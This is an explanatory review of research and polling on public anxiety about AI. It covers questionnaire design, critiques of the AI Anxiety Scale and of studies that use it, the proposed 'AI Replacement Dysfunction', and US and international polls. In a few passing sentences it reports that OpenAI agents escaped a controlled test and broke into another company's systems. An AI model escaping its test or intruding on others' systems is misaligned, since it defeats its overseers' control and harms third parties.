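A person can hold one of these fears and find another silly. Suppose a woman thinks AI is overrated because every chatbot she has tried invents facts. She has little reason to fear superintelligence, because she doesn't expect AI to get that good. But a fake video only has to fool people briefly, so she may fear fakes as much as anyone, or more if she thinks people trust machines too readily. She also has some reason to fear losing her job, because her employer may replace her with software that does the work worse but costs less.

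Conversely, an engineer who builds AI systems may fear extinction but feel quite sure that he can keep up, spot a fake and find another job. Calling him more or less anxious about AI than the woman would be a mistake, because they are worried about different things.

A measure that eases one fear can worsen another or leave it unaddressed. Practicing with chatbots helps people who can't keep up, but it may also make them more dependent on the technology. If platforms checked the identity of everyone who uploaded a video, fakes would be harder to spread, but surveillance would be easier. Halting the training of more powerful models would reassure Coxon, but scammers would still have the voice-cloning software they use today.

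### How researchers build a questionnaire

To measure such fears, psychologists write statements, called items, and ask people to rate their agreement with each, typically from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 or 7 ("strongly agree"). They test the items on a small group, reword any that confuse people, and then give the revised list to several hundred more.

Researchers then look for answers that vary together. People who say that learning to use AI makes them anxious may also tend to say that reading an AI manual does, while neither answer helps much in predicting whether they find humanoid robots scary. The researchers would infer that one attitude lies behind the first two answers and a different one behind the third. A group of items whose answers vary together is called a factor. Exploratory factor analysis finds such groups in the data. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers state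 the groups in advance and test whether the data, ideally from other people, fit them.

Factor analysis can only group the items on a questionnaire, so a questionnaire with no item on fakes can't produce a factor for fakes. Researchers read the items in each group and choose a label for it, and nothing in the calculation prevents a bad choice.

Researchers also report how consistently people answer items that belong together, usually with Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1. If k items have an average correlation of r, alpha is roughly kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), so for a given r it rises with the number of items. With 21 items, an average correlation of only 0.3 gives an alpha of 0.9, which most researchers would call excellent. A high alpha is a good sign that the answers are not random, but it doesn't show that the items measure one thing.

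Some questionnaires cover specific uses of AI rather than AI in general. Kieslich and Lünich (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, surveyed 891 people about the threat from AI in loan decisions, job recruitment and medical treatment. They also distinguished four kinds of task that a system might perform. This makes the questionnaire longer, but respondents are at least thinking of the same thing when they answer.

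*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) describes a 13-item AI anxiety scale drafted by a newer method, which initially uses answers simulated by a language model instead of human respondents. The scale covers competence, jobs, the stress of adapting, privacy and the possibility of AI tools becoming conscious. The researchers intend to validate it in the traditional way before submitting it for publication. They are right to wait, since simulated answers reflect how a model expects people to respond.

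### The Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale

Many studies of AI anxiety use the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale (AIAS), which Wang and Wang published in 2019. People rate its 21 items from 1 to 7, and the items are grouped into four factors. *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*, which uses a Chinese version, assigns eight items to learning, six to job replacement, four to "sociotechnical blindness" and three to "AI configuration".

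The learning items include "Learning how to interact with an AI technology/product makes me anxious." One job replacement item is "I am afraid that AI techniques/products will replace someone's job." The AI configuration factor covers machines that resemble people, with items such as "I find humanoid AI techniques/products scary." According to *AI self-efficacy and anxiety among university teachers*, Wang and Wang reported an alpha of 0.964 for the whole scale, 0.974 for learning, 0.961 for AI configuration, and 0.917 for both job replacement and sociotechnical blindness.

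These figures are very high, and the one for learning may be too high. By the formula above, an alpha of 0.974 for eight items implies an average correlation between items of about 0.82. People gave nearly the same answer to every item, probably because learning to use an AI product, learning to interact with it and learning how it works are much the same experience. Eight such items measure one fear precisely, but they cover no wider a range of fears than two or three would.

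The name "job replacement" is misleading. Sivenas, a Greek education researcher, prints three items from that factor in full, and none mentions a job. They express fears that AI "may make us dependent", "may make us even lazier" and "may replace humans". The first two are fears about what people will become if they let AI do too much for them, and someone with a job for life could have both. The items may still belong together, because all of them concern machines that do things in people's place. But a high score on this factor doesn't show that someone fears unemployment. Researchers also disagree about which factor the dependence item belongs to. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* gives it as an example of sociotechnical blindness. That study relates anxiety to dependence on AI, so a student who knows he relies on a chatbot too much could score higher on both measures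 for that reason.

Johnson and Verdicchio used "sociotechnical blindness" for the mistake of fearing AI while overlooking the people and institutions without which it does nothing. Wang and Wang gave the same name to a factor in their scale about AI's misuse and malfunction. Someone who fears that people will misuse AI is thinking about people, so a high score on this factor may indicate nearly the opposite of what Johnson and Verdicchio meant.

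Later researchers have had to guess what the name means. *Digital Self‐Efficacy, AI Anxiety, Academic Burnout*, a study of nursing students, defines the factor as an inability to understand AI's inner workings, and moves the fear of malfunction to AI configuration. *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals*, a meta-analysis, defines it as beliefs about people's lack of knowledge of AI. The study of Chinese music students calls it perceived sociotechnical risk, which seems the best description of the four. Jo describes it as concerns about dependence on AI and the exclusion of humans. All four describe the same group of items, but someone who read only these summaries would think the researchers had measured different things.

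The abbreviation AIAS is ambiguous too. Grassini's *Development and validation of the AI Attitude Scale (AIAS-4)* uses it for a short questionnaire about attitudes to AI in general. *Psychometric validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale* introduces another AIAS, for researchers who use AI in academic writing.

Li and Huang proposed a longer list a year after Wang and Wang. As Jo summarises it, its eight dimensions are anxiety about privacy, biased behaviour, job replacement, learning, existential risk, ethical violations, artificial consciousness and lack of transparency. This list better matches what people fear, since it explicitly includes existential risk and separates bias from lack of transparency. Both lists predate ChatGPT, and neither has a dimension for fakes, which would now be an obvious addition, or for powerlessness over the pace of change.

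Jo proposes regrouping Li and Huang's eight fears into five for clinical use: failing to keep up, losing one's role, distrust of AI systems, the blurring line between humans and machines, and catastrophe. The proposal is based on a literature review, and Jo has not tested whether patients' fears divide this way.

### Two recent studies

For *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* (2025), Uğur and Dursun surveyed 1,151 adults in Türkiye, online and on paper, between July and October 2024. Respondents rated 63 items from existing questionnaires on a scale of 1 to 5. Uğur and Dursun found nine factors in the answers of 806 respondents and tested them on the other 345.

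Uğur and Dursun list nine dimensions of AI-related anxiety. Seven could be considered fears: general AI anxiety, discomfort when interacting with AI, "technoparanoia" about surveillance and misuse, fear of an AI revolt, job replacement, sociotechnical blindness, and a general avoidance of new technology. The other two are confidence with technology and willingness to learn about AI. Willingness to learn is not a fear, but it scored highest in their study, at 4.03 out of 5. General AI anxiety averaged 3.70, fear of a revolt 3.03 and job replacement 2.88.

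The fears were related but distinct. Anxiety about jobs and fear of a revolt had a correlation of 0.417, so a person's score on one accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in the other. Age made no significant difference to any of the nine fears. People who used AI were more anxious about it in general than people who did not (3.82 against 3.60). The gap is small, but it doesn't fit the idea that familiarity reduces the fear. Men were slightly more uncomfortable interacting with AI, and women scored slightly higher on technoparanoia.

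Uğur and Dursun's main finding is that technoparanoia and sociotechnical blindness were the strongest predictors of general AI anxiety. This doesn't support Johnson and Verdicchio, because Uğur and Dursun changed the meaning of sociotechnical blindness again. Their sample item is "People often overlook the societal consequences of AI," so a high scorer believes that other people are blind. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes the factor in the same way. People who think society neglects the risks of AI are therefore more anxious about AI, which is unsurprising and doesn't show whether they are confused about it.

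The item counts are also inconsistent. Uğur and Dursun credit four of their scales, with 34 items in all, to Wang and Wang, whose questionnaire has only 21, so some items must be new or repeated. If the scales for general anxiety and its supposed predictors share wording, that alone would make them correlate. The test of whether the answers suited factor analysis has 190 degrees of freedom, which is correct for 20 items, but 63 items would give 1,953.

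The regression, which estimates each factor's link to general anxiety while holding the others constant, has similar faults. Dividing a coefficient by its standard error should give the t-value beside it, but for willingness to learn the division gives about −9.7 and the table lists −3.83. Uğur and Dursun recommend AI education partly because this coefficient makes willingness to learn look protective. In the simple correlation, people who were keener to learn about AI were more anxious about it, and at 0.609 this was the strongest correlation they reported. Uğur and Dursun explain that the sign reversed once they took other fears into account. That can happen, but with these errors in the table it would be unwise to rely on the reversal.

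*ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (Sivenas, 2025) describes a course of about eight hours that taught 109 sixteen-year-olds at three Greek high schools to use ChatGPT. The students summarised documents, made images, wrote a CV for an imaginary summer job and saw the chatbot give confident wrong answers. They then answered 11 of the 21 items on the AI Anxiety Scale (AIAS), eight about learning and three about job replacement. Their anxiety averaged 3.09 out of 7 for learning and 4.07 for job replacement.

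Sivenas concludes that the students worried AI might threaten their future employment. But the three "job replacement" items were about dependence, laziness and replacing humans, and the students agreed most with the one about laziness, at 4.46. So the study is better evidence that teenagers fear becoming lazy than that they fear unemployment.

There was practically no correlation between the students' anxiety and their attitudes to AI (r = −0.05), so in this group at least, those who liked AI were about as anxious as those who didn't. The 34 students who had used ChatGPT before the course liked AI more than their classmates did, but were not significantly less anxious.

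Of the 36 students interviewed, 11 were anxious about the chatbot's feedback, a fear that none of the questionnaire's items covers. The chatbot always suggested another revision, which made them feel that their work would never be "good enough". This is close to the fear of losing one's worth, but these students feared being judged by a machine rather than outdone by one. *The Age of Human Comparison With AI* (2026) introduces a questionnaire for people who compare their own competence with AI's, which might have detected some of this anxiety.

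### What the scores can and can't show

Both studies questioned people only once, so, as Uğur and Dursun acknowledge, they can't separate causes from effects. AI users may be more anxious because using AI alarms them, because anxiety about falling behind led them to start using it, or because they work in jobs that both require AI and are at risk from it. Sivenas's students answered only after the lessons, and there was no comparison group, so the study can't show whether the lessons made them more or less anxious.

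The respondents were also volunteers, whom Uğur and Dursun recruited through university mailing lists, social media, schools and community settings. Such a sample is reasonable for studying how fears relate to one another but poor for estimating how common they are. This may be why studies disagree about age. Jo cites research in which AI anxiety was particularly high among people aged 60 and over, whereas Uğur and Dursun found no effect of age.

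Two of Uğur and Dursun's items, "AI technologies will lead to widespread job losses" and "AI may one day act against human control," are also predictions, which people can agree with even if they aren't anxious. The calm call-centre worker might well score high for job anxiety, and Hubinger would presumably score high for "cybernetic revolt fear" whatever he feels. The label "technoparanoia" is also a problem, since it implies that a worry about surveillance is baseless, which no questionnaire can establish.

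A total score is even harder to interpret, because someone with a few strong fears can score the same as someone with none. Suppose a man is terrified of AI's misuse, malfunctions and humanlike forms, but isn't worried about anything else. He answers 7 to every AIAS item on sociotechnical blindness and AI configuration and 1 to the other fourteen, for a total of 63. A woman who slightly disagrees with every statement answers 3 throughout and also scores 63.

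Because eight of the 21 items are about learning, the total also depends more on anxiety about learning to use AI than on any other fear. Totals from different studies may not be comparable. Most versions score each item from 1 to 7, but the study of nursing students used a five-point scale, and the meta-analysis of healthcare staff includes studies that used a shortened version with 16 items. A person who gave the middle answer to every item would score 84 on the original scale and 63 on the five-point one.

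A total score can be useful when, for example, a school gives the same students the same questionnaire before and after a course. A large fall in the total would suggest that something had improved, and the four separate scores would show what. For most other purposes, it is better to ignore the total and look at the separate scores, and better still to read the items.

### AI Replacement Dysfunction

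In September 2025, McNamara and Thornton of the University of Florida proposed in *Artificial Intelligence Replacement Dysfunction (AIRD)* that clinicians recognise a condition caused by an intense, persistent fear of losing one's job to AI or becoming obsolete. They say the fear is often severe enough to disrupt a person's life. Symptoms may include anxiety, insomnia, paranoia, hopelessness, resentment and loss of professional identity, typically without another psychiatric disorder or substance use to explain them. They recommend established treatments, such as cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia. They also want therapists to help patients find a sense of self beyond their job titles, and clinicians to advise employers, unions and governments.

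McNamara and Thornton report no cases or survey, and they "predict" what clinicians will see. They state that AIRD is not a formal DSM diagnosis. According to Cureus, the journal that published the paper, McNamara was then a second-year psychology student who had noticed a rise in AI-related layoffs, and Thornton is a psychiatrist.

They offer a five-item screening questionnaire, with each item scored from 0 to 4, and suggest that a total of 10 or more may indicate distress worth exploring. They add that other researchers still need to validate it and settle the cut-off. As with other questionnaires that add up scores, the total doesn't show which items produced it. A 64-year-old translator could reach 10 with zeros for worry and distress if he strongly agreed that his skills are becoming obsolete (4), skipped articles about AI because they bore him (4), and had some trouble imagining a future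 in a career he is about to leave (2).

A stronger doubt is whether the condition needs its own name. People also become anxious, sleepless and ashamed when their factory moves abroad. McNamara and Thornton tell clinicians to check for major depression and adjustment disorder, which AIRD can resemble. Nobody has yet shown that distress over AI takes a different course from other distress about work or responds to different treatment, and a separate diagnosis would need evidence of one or the other. Jo, reviewing the wider field a year later, treats AI anxiety as a source of stress that can worsen existing problems, and describes the evidence that it causes psychiatric symptoms as limited. One study Jo cites, a survey of 217 Romanian adults, found that stress from AI technology accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in their anxiety. It was also a single survey, and it used a general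 measure of technostress.

Coverage was less cautious than the paper. Gizmodo wrote that workers were "increasingly suffering" from the fear of being replaced, although it noted that there was little evidence so far of large job losses. The headline of the University of Florida's own article, *UF researchers identify mental health effects of AI-driven job insecurity* (2026), suggests a discovery, but according to the article, McNamara was still looking for a research project in which to collect formal data on the condition.

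## How many people feel it

Questionnaires like the AIAS show how one fear relates to another, but researchers mostly give them to students and volunteers. To find out how common the fears are, pollsters recruit a sample, often by drawing addresses at random, and weight the answers so that the sample matches the population in traits such as age and education. They also publish a margin of error, which for 1,000 people is about three percentage points either way. Chance in picking the sample would rarely put the result further than that from the true figure. The margin doesn't cover errors caused by the wording of a question, which strongly affects answers about AI.

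### Pew's question

The most useful series of polls comes from the Pew Research Center in the United States. Pew asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points, and published the earlier results alongside the new ones. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks the answers down by age. The table gives percentages of American adults, and its last two columns show the share who were more concerned than excited in two of Pew's four age groups.

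| Fieldwork | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, aged 18–29 | More concerned, aged 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 | 41 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 | 43 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 | 59 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 | 56 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 52 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 | 47 |

In 2021 Pew used a longer question, which explained that AI programs learn tasks that people typically do. The wording change probably made little difference, since the 2021 and 2022 results are almost the same.

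Nearly all of the rise, 14 points, came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. The December fieldwork took place within weeks of ChatGPT's release, when many people had not yet tried it. Since that summer the total has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent, and the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The increase is hard to interpret because some of it may reflect lost excitement rather than greater worry. Over the same months the "equally both" group shrank by ten points and the "more excited" group by five. Someone who was fairly concerned and fairly excited in 2022, and then lost his excitement, would have moved into the "more concerned" group without becoming any more worried. His answer to Pew's question would be the same as that of someone who had become frightened.

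There have also been two large shifts by age since 2023, though the total has stayed flat. Concern among adults under 30 has risen by 13 points, despite a small dip in 2024, and in June 2026 a majority of them were more concerned than excited for the first time. Over the same three years, concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell by 12 points. The younger group was much less concerned than the older one in 2023 but is now more concerned. Pew, and newspapers after it, have drawn more attention to the rise among the young than to the similar fall among the older group. Excitement has dropped in every age group since 2021, and among under-30s it fell from 25 per cent to 11.

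Answers to some other poll questions have changed more than answers to Pew's. In March 2026, 55 per cent of respondents to Quinnipiac University's national poll expected AI to do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Pew's figure rose by two points between June 2025 and June 2026. Pew's series alone therefore does not show that American opinion of AI stopped changing in 2023.

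### The country's jobs and one's own

In the same survey, Pew asked how AI would affect the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. Of those surveyed, 71 per cent expected fewer jobs, up from 64 per cent in August 2024, and only 5 per cent expected more. Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61 to 73 per cent. Those aged 65 and over were the least likely to expect fewer, at 63 per cent.

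Asking people whether AI will reduce the number of jobs in the country doesn't measure their anxiety, because a calm call-centre worker could make the same forecast as a colleague who can't sleep. It also doesn't measure whether they expect to be affected themselves. The polling company YouGov (2026) questioned 1,099 American citizens from 31 March to 2 April, and many apparently thought AI was more likely to take other people's jobs than their own. Of all respondents, 64 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country. Among those with a job, 41 per cent expected it to reduce the number in their own industry, and 36 per cent were very or somewhat concerned about losing their job to AI or having their hours or pay cut because of it. Only 14 per cent were very concerned.

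People make the same distinction when the subject is not work. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Forty per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 31 per cent expected a negative effect on themselves. In the YouGov poll, the corresponding figures were 46 and 28 per cent.

People may worry more about AI's effect on society than on themselves because they underestimate threats to themselves, or because they take their view of society from alarming news and their view of their own lives from experience. This gap isn't peculiar to AI. In Echelon Insights' *April 2026 Consumer Omnibus* (2026), 61 per cent of Americans thought the country's economic situation was getting worse, and 39 per cent thought their own was.

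Poll results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Asked whether they saw AI as an opportunity or a threat, 45 per cent of respondents in the Echelon poll chose opportunity and 38 per cent chose threat. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 84 per cent of registered voters considered AI a threat to American workers. Fewer said the same of competition from foreign workers (74 per cent), large corporations (73 per cent) or illegal immigration (60 per cent). The two results are compatible, because a voter can think that AI threatens some workers but is an opportunity overall. Even so, a journalist could cite a respectable poll to show either that Americans fear AI or that they don't.

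### A ranking of American fears

Chapman University in California has run a yearly survey of Americans' fears since 2014, ranking a long list of possible misfortunes by the share of people who are "afraid" or "very afraid" of each. In the 2026 survey, conducted in the spring, AI entered the top ten for the first time. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* gives the main results from a little over 1,200 respondents. Corrupt government officials ranked first, as in almost every year, at 61.1 per cent, followed by another world war. "AI harming the political process" ranked third, at 51.9 per cent, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, at 49.7 per cent.

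Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* reports that people also feared AI's effects on the environment, employment and personal relationships, with the last two both ranking in the top 25. David Brancaccio, the programme's correspondent, pointed out that the highest-ranked fears were about what AI might do to whole systems and not "robots stole my job". This agrees with the polls that ask separately about the country and the individual, and with Chapman University's earlier results. In *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024), 46.8 per cent were afraid of AI replacing people in the workforce, while only 30.1 per cent were afraid of being unemployed.

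Chapman's lists don't show that fear of AI is rising, even though AI items reached the top ten in 2026. Popular Science mistakenly writes that 2026 was the first year in which Chapman asked about AI. The item on the workforce was there in 2024 and again in Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), at 49.2 per cent. According to Chapman University's *CSAF Wave 11 Methodology Report* (2025), the 2025 survey had 1,015 participants, so the rise of 2.4 points is within the margin of error. The workforce item appears to have been the only one about AI in 2024 and 2025. If so, the items on politics and the economy entered the top ten the first time Chapman asked about them, and nobody knows how they would have ranked before.

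The order within the top ten is not reliable either. The margin of error in 2026 was 3.79 points, which makes the places from third to tenth a toss-up, as Popular Science concedes. The headline of *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026) nevertheless compares AI with "a loved one getting cancer". Chapman's item was about a loved one becoming seriously ill. It scored 51.8 per cent, a tenth of a point below AI harming the political process, which is a difference of roughly one person in a survey of about 1,200.

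Even a large lead would be hard to interpret, because respondents rate how frightening each bad outcome on the list is without saying how likely it is. Someone who thinks AI probably won't harm elections could still find the possibility frightening. And few people who rate both chatbots and a sister's illness as frightening would think about the two in the same way.

### Extinction and loss of control

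Four American polls from September and October 2026 asked about the worst outcome, and the results range from a third of the public to nearly three-quarters.

The highest figure is in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, in which 38 per cent of adults were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended on 5 October, 62 per cent of voters said that AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. The lowest figure is from a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, published in the second half of October, in which 33 per cent saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead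 to human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

The differences are mostly what one would expect from the wording. "Could potentially threaten" is easy to agree with, since someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand can reasonably be somewhat concerned about it. On Fritz's account of anxiety, that person might even be right to be anxious. "High risk" is more demanding but also ambiguous, because it can mean that extinction is likely or that any appreciable chance of extinction is too high. Hubinger, who puts the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade, would probably choose "high risk", although he thinks humanity will more likely than not survive the decade.

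The 33 per cent figure for extinction is unlikely to be a considered estimate, though. In the same poll, 34 per cent saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, which chatbots already do for many of their users. It is hard to believe that the public weighed the evidence and found the two outcomes about equally probable. Some respondents probably used both questions to express a general opinion of AI.

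Extinction was also the least common of the five worries in the ABC poll. More people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73 per cent), eliminating many jobs (65 per cent), leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62 per cent) and increasing economic inequality (54 per cent). When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents doing so. Loss of control is therefore a widespread worry, but it isn't the main one for most Americans.

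The overall figures also hide a fairly new political split. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 about AI causing the end of humanity. In 2026 the shares were 61 and 44 per cent. The ABC poll found a similar gap, with 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans seeing a high risk of extinction. Both groups lived through the same developments in AI between 2023 and 2026, so political allegiance must explain part of the change, either in how people judge the danger or in what they are willing to tell a pollster.

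### After the warnings of 2026

Pew finished its fieldwork in June, before OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and broken into another company's systems, and before Coxon resigned. Later polls show little increase in anxiety about AI.

The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, less than two weeks after Coxon's posts. Sixty-nine per cent had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Thirty-nine per cent thought AI was having a negative impact on society, the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. But the share had been 36 per cent in August, and with a sample of that size the three-point rise may be chance. In Quinnipiac's polling, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good at the end of September, slightly below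 the 55 per cent of March. In October, 62 per cent told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control, about the same share as in August 2025.

In February, 63 per cent of respondents to a Pew poll thought that AI was advancing too quickly. In October, a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that 64 per cent thought it was developing "too fast", according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The pollsters and the wording differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

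It seems that most Americans heard the summer's news but few changed their answers. Perhaps they had already expected something like it, or had already chosen the most worried answer available. Someone who was "very concerned" in the spring and is more concerned now would give the same answer in both polls.

### Other countries

Americans are more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026), a summary of five years of Pew surveys. The contrast with China is especially large. Sajadieh (2026) writes in *Americans are down on AI. These two caricatures are to blame* that the two countries invest in AI on a similar scale but are "worlds apart in public sentiment".

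Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, analysed provisional data from the World Values Survey, an academic project that asks people in many countries about their beliefs. The data covered 40,960 people in 24 countries who were asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity. They sorted respondents into eleven groups by their values and social position, without using their views on AI. The share with a favourable view ranged from 49.1 to 62.2 per cent across the groups. In the ABC poll, 42 per cent of Americans said that AI was good for society. The comparison is rough because one question asked about humanity and the other about society, but the result is in the same direction as Pew's.

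Flanders and Nungsari found that optimism about science and technology in general was the best predictor of a favourable view of AI, and it was among the leading predictors in every country. In any poll like this, somebody who says that AI is bad for humanity may be judging AI or modern technology as a whole. But the group of countries with the most favourable average view was religious and traditional, and its people were not especially optimistic about science. The paper is a preprint that no journal has reviewed, and correlations of this kind can't show why one country is more worried than another.

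### Concern, fear, anxiety and opinions about policy

Few of these polls include a question about anxiety. Pew asks about concern, which can be much more common than fear. In YouGov's poll of April 2026, Americans could choose as many descriptions of their feelings about advances in AI as they liked, and 47 per cent chose "concerned" while 23 per cent chose "scared". The most common choice was "cautious" (54 per cent). "Sceptical" got 38 per cent, "hopeful" 23 per cent and "overwhelmed" 14 per cent.

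Headline writers often ignore the difference between believing AI is dangerous and being scared of it. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a Politico poll, apparently the one in The Express Tribune, in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. But going by YouGov's April figures, most Americans who believe this did not tick the box for being scared.

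Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026) is a rare exception. On 18 and 19 June, the polling company asked 1,690 adults whether they agreed with the statement "I feel anxious about the rise of AI". This wording is closer to the subject than Pew's, but people may have any or all of the eight fears in mind when they respond to "the rise of AI". People also tend to agree with statements in polls, which raises the score for any feeling listed. Polls of this kind also don't establish how strong the feeling is or how often it returns, which a doctor would want to know.

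Other questions concern policy. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent thought slowing down AI development would be good and 13 per cent thought it would be bad. Quinnipiac found that 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, 47 per cent wanted them to slow down, and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these delayed development. People can support safety standards for AI without being afraid of it, as they do for lifts, although writers sometimes cite such figures as evidence of fear. In the Quinnipiac poll, a quarter of respondents were not so concerned, or not concerned at all, about AI threatening human survival, and only 14 per cent did not support the standards, so at least one American in ten must support them without being worried about survival.

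### Polls by companies with something to sell

Two of the most quoted figures for AI anxiety itself come from companies that treat it. *What is AI anxiety?*, published by the meditation app maker Calm, reports that 29 per cent of American adults felt anxious about AI and 18 per cent described their feelings as fear or dread. Thriveworks found that roughly one American in four named AI as a source of anxiety, a figure Boston 25 News also published.

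The companies have a commercial interest in anxiety. Calm's article links to its own meditations after nearly every tip, and the Thriveworks article recommends therapy. But their numbers don't look inflated, since they are well below Pew's 52 per cent and close to the 23 per cent of Americans who told YouGov that they were scared.

They carry less weight mainly because they are hard to check. Calm at least gives its dates, 21 and 22 March 2023, and its sample, 450 people chosen to match the population in age, gender, race and region. A sample of that size has a margin of error of nearly five points, so the true figure behind the 29 per cent could have been anywhere from 24 to 34. Calm also ran the poll more than three years ago, in the middle of the period when Pew's figure jumped. In the same poll, 31 per cent were excited about AI and 31 per cent were optimistic, but people who repeat the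 29 per cent seldom mention this.

Thriveworks' article doesn't give the sample, the dates or the question. One in four would be remarkable if people named AI unprompted, but if they chose it from a list of things that might make them anxious, the figure's significance depends on how many chose money or politics. The article also presents, as a similar result, a study of more than 20,000 adults in which heavier users of AI had more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Those symptoms could have any cause, and a lonely person who talks to a chatbot every night could have them without worrying about AI.

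Companies that make AI also pay for polls. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* covers a survey of 51,993 people aged 16 and over that Anthropic commissioned from YouGov, an established pollster, in November and December 2025. Job loss was the most common fear, and the margin of error for a sample that large is less than half a point. Anthropic's interests are less clear than Calm's, since it both sells AI and warns about it, but it did decide what to ask, and a large sample can't make up for questions the survey left out.

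## Where the fear comes from

Polls recorded a jump in concern about AI in the United States between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, but they can't show what caused it. Commentators usually blame science fiction, the newspapers, the heads of AI companies or a shaky job market, and any of these could be right. To find out, a researcher would have to compare people exposed to the supposed cause with similar people who weren't, preferably after assigning the exposure at random. Researchers have done this with news headlines. For most of the other proposed causes, the evidence consists of history, correlations and expert opinion.

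It also matters whether a source of AI anxiety depends on how AI behaves. Some sources don't, just as a film can make a swimmer afraid of sharks even if sharks are harmless. Others do, at least partly, such as a warning from an engineer who has watched a model break out of its test environment.

### Frankenstein and the robots

In Mary Shelley's 1818 novel *Frankenstein*, a scientist makes a living being, abandons it in horror, and dies at the end of their feud. Karel Čapek's early 1920s play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot", and its robots rise up and exterminate the people who made them. Isaac Asimov later called this fear the "Frankenstein complex". In his stories, ordinary people expect robots to replace or dominate them, and they recoil most from the robots that look most human.

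When Oren Etzioni applied Asimov's phrase to people who worry about superintelligence, he also borrowed the assumption that their fear is mostly mistaken. The public in Asimov's stories is mostly wrong to be afraid because the robots obey a law that forbids them to harm a human being. Companies train their models to avoid doing harm, but nobody has found a way to make that training as dependable as Asimov's laws.

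It is hard to find good evidence that stories like these make people anxious today. In *Fearing the Robot Apocalypse*, Lemay, Basnet and Doleck blame popular tales of killer robots for some AI anxiety. They surveyed 65 computer science students at one American college, using the AIAS and a questionnaire about technology in general. Students who were uneasy about new technology scored higher on all four AIAS factors, with standardised coefficients between 0.33 and 0.47. But the researchers didn't ask what the students had read or watched, so the survey can't connect the anxiety to tales of killer robots. Some of the specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* also blame popular culture. One said that Bostrom and Tegmark tell wonderful stories, which makes their scenarios easy to talk about but doesn't make them the greatest risk. That is a fair warning about vivid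 examples, but the specialists were giving untested opinions about the public.

Old stories also can't explain why Pew's figure for concern rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, since *Frankenstein* was already more than two hundred years old. At most, the stories influence what people picture once something else has alarmed them, and that picture may not match the danger well. Čapek's robots rebel, whereas the machine in Bostrom's example puts electrodes in people's faces because someone told it to make them smile. A reader who is alarmed by Hubinger's warning and imagines an army of resentful robots is taking that image from fiction.

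### Earlier scares about machines

Economists have argued about whether machines hurt workers since before factories were common. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) traces the worry from the 1760s to the 1930s. In 1772 Thomas Mortimer hoped never to see sawmills at work, because they would put thousands of useful people out of a job. David Ricardo, one of the leading economists of his time, had thought machinery was good for everyone, but in 1821 he announced that he had changed his mind. He reasoned that whatever employers spent on machines came out of the money available for wages.

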